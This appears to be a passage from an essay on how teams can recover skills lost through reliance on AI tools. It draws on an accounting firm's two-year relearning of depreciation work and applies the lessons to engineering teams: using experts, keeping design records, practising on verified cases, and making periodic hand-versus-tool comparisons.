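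This is one reason to start practising a lost skill before it is needed. The Anthropic engineer who expected to regain fading skills if they were ever needed could be right about skills practised for years, but someone who had worked with AI from the first day would be wrong to share that confidence.

### What a team needs in order to recover

Restoring a lost skill requires someone who knows what correct work looks like. AccComp could call on the software maker's consultants, who understood both the program and Finnish depreciation, and on the director of its accounting unit, who also knew the subject well. Without them, the accountants might have taught each other their mistakes. The makers of a general AI tool are unlikely to fill this role for an engineering firm, because they do not know why the firm designed its control system as it did. The firm would have to rely on its own experienced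 engineers or on others in the same field.

Hiring such a person can restore a team's ability even if no existing member improves. But it also concentrates that ability in one employee, as AccComp had done with its key user. The company later tried to spread the knowledge by having accountants solve problems among themselves and turn to the team leader only when they were stuck. An engineering team could do the same with difficult reviews. This would take longer than asking the expert first, but the others would get the practice.

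AccComp's accountants could learn from the program's past work because good records showed them the inputs and outputs of a calculation, and they could try to reconstruct the steps between. The reports had satisfied the tax office and the auditors at the time, so they were probably right. Old AI-generated designs do not deserve the same trust merely because the firm used them. A firm should keep the requirements and test results with each design, and note any faults that appeared later, so that people who study it know which parts worked well.

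Practice cases need answers that someone has confirmed independently. The accountants practised on such cases in workshops. For engineers, past failures would be a good source of cases because the firm already knows the cause. The trainer can give a group the unrepaired program, withhold the explanation, and let them look for the fault without AI. Some cases should contain no fault. Otherwise people learn to keep looking until they find something to object to, which is easier than deciding that work is sound.

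Recovery also takes time, and a firm has the least time to spare when it discovers the problem. AccComp's accountants had to relearn the work while doing more of it than before and answering to clients who questioned their figures. Their manager called this period "excruciating". The improvement took about two years, in a fairly narrow area of accounting with written rules. An engineering team might recover faster if most of its members once had the skill, or much more slowly if most never did, but no study here measures recovery in either case.

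AccComp would have found it easier to restore its accountants' skills if it had started before switching the program off. Once a quarter, for example, an accountant could have prepared one client's report by hand and then compared it with the program's version. Any difference would have revealed a gap in the accountant's knowledge or, occasionally, an error in the program. The first comparison would have exposed the missing allocations while the program still produced them and the key user could still explain their purpose. Engineers can do the same with an AI tool that works well, by designing a small part of a project themselves before looking at the tool's proposal. They should have an experienced colleague judge any disagreement, because the tool is not always right.
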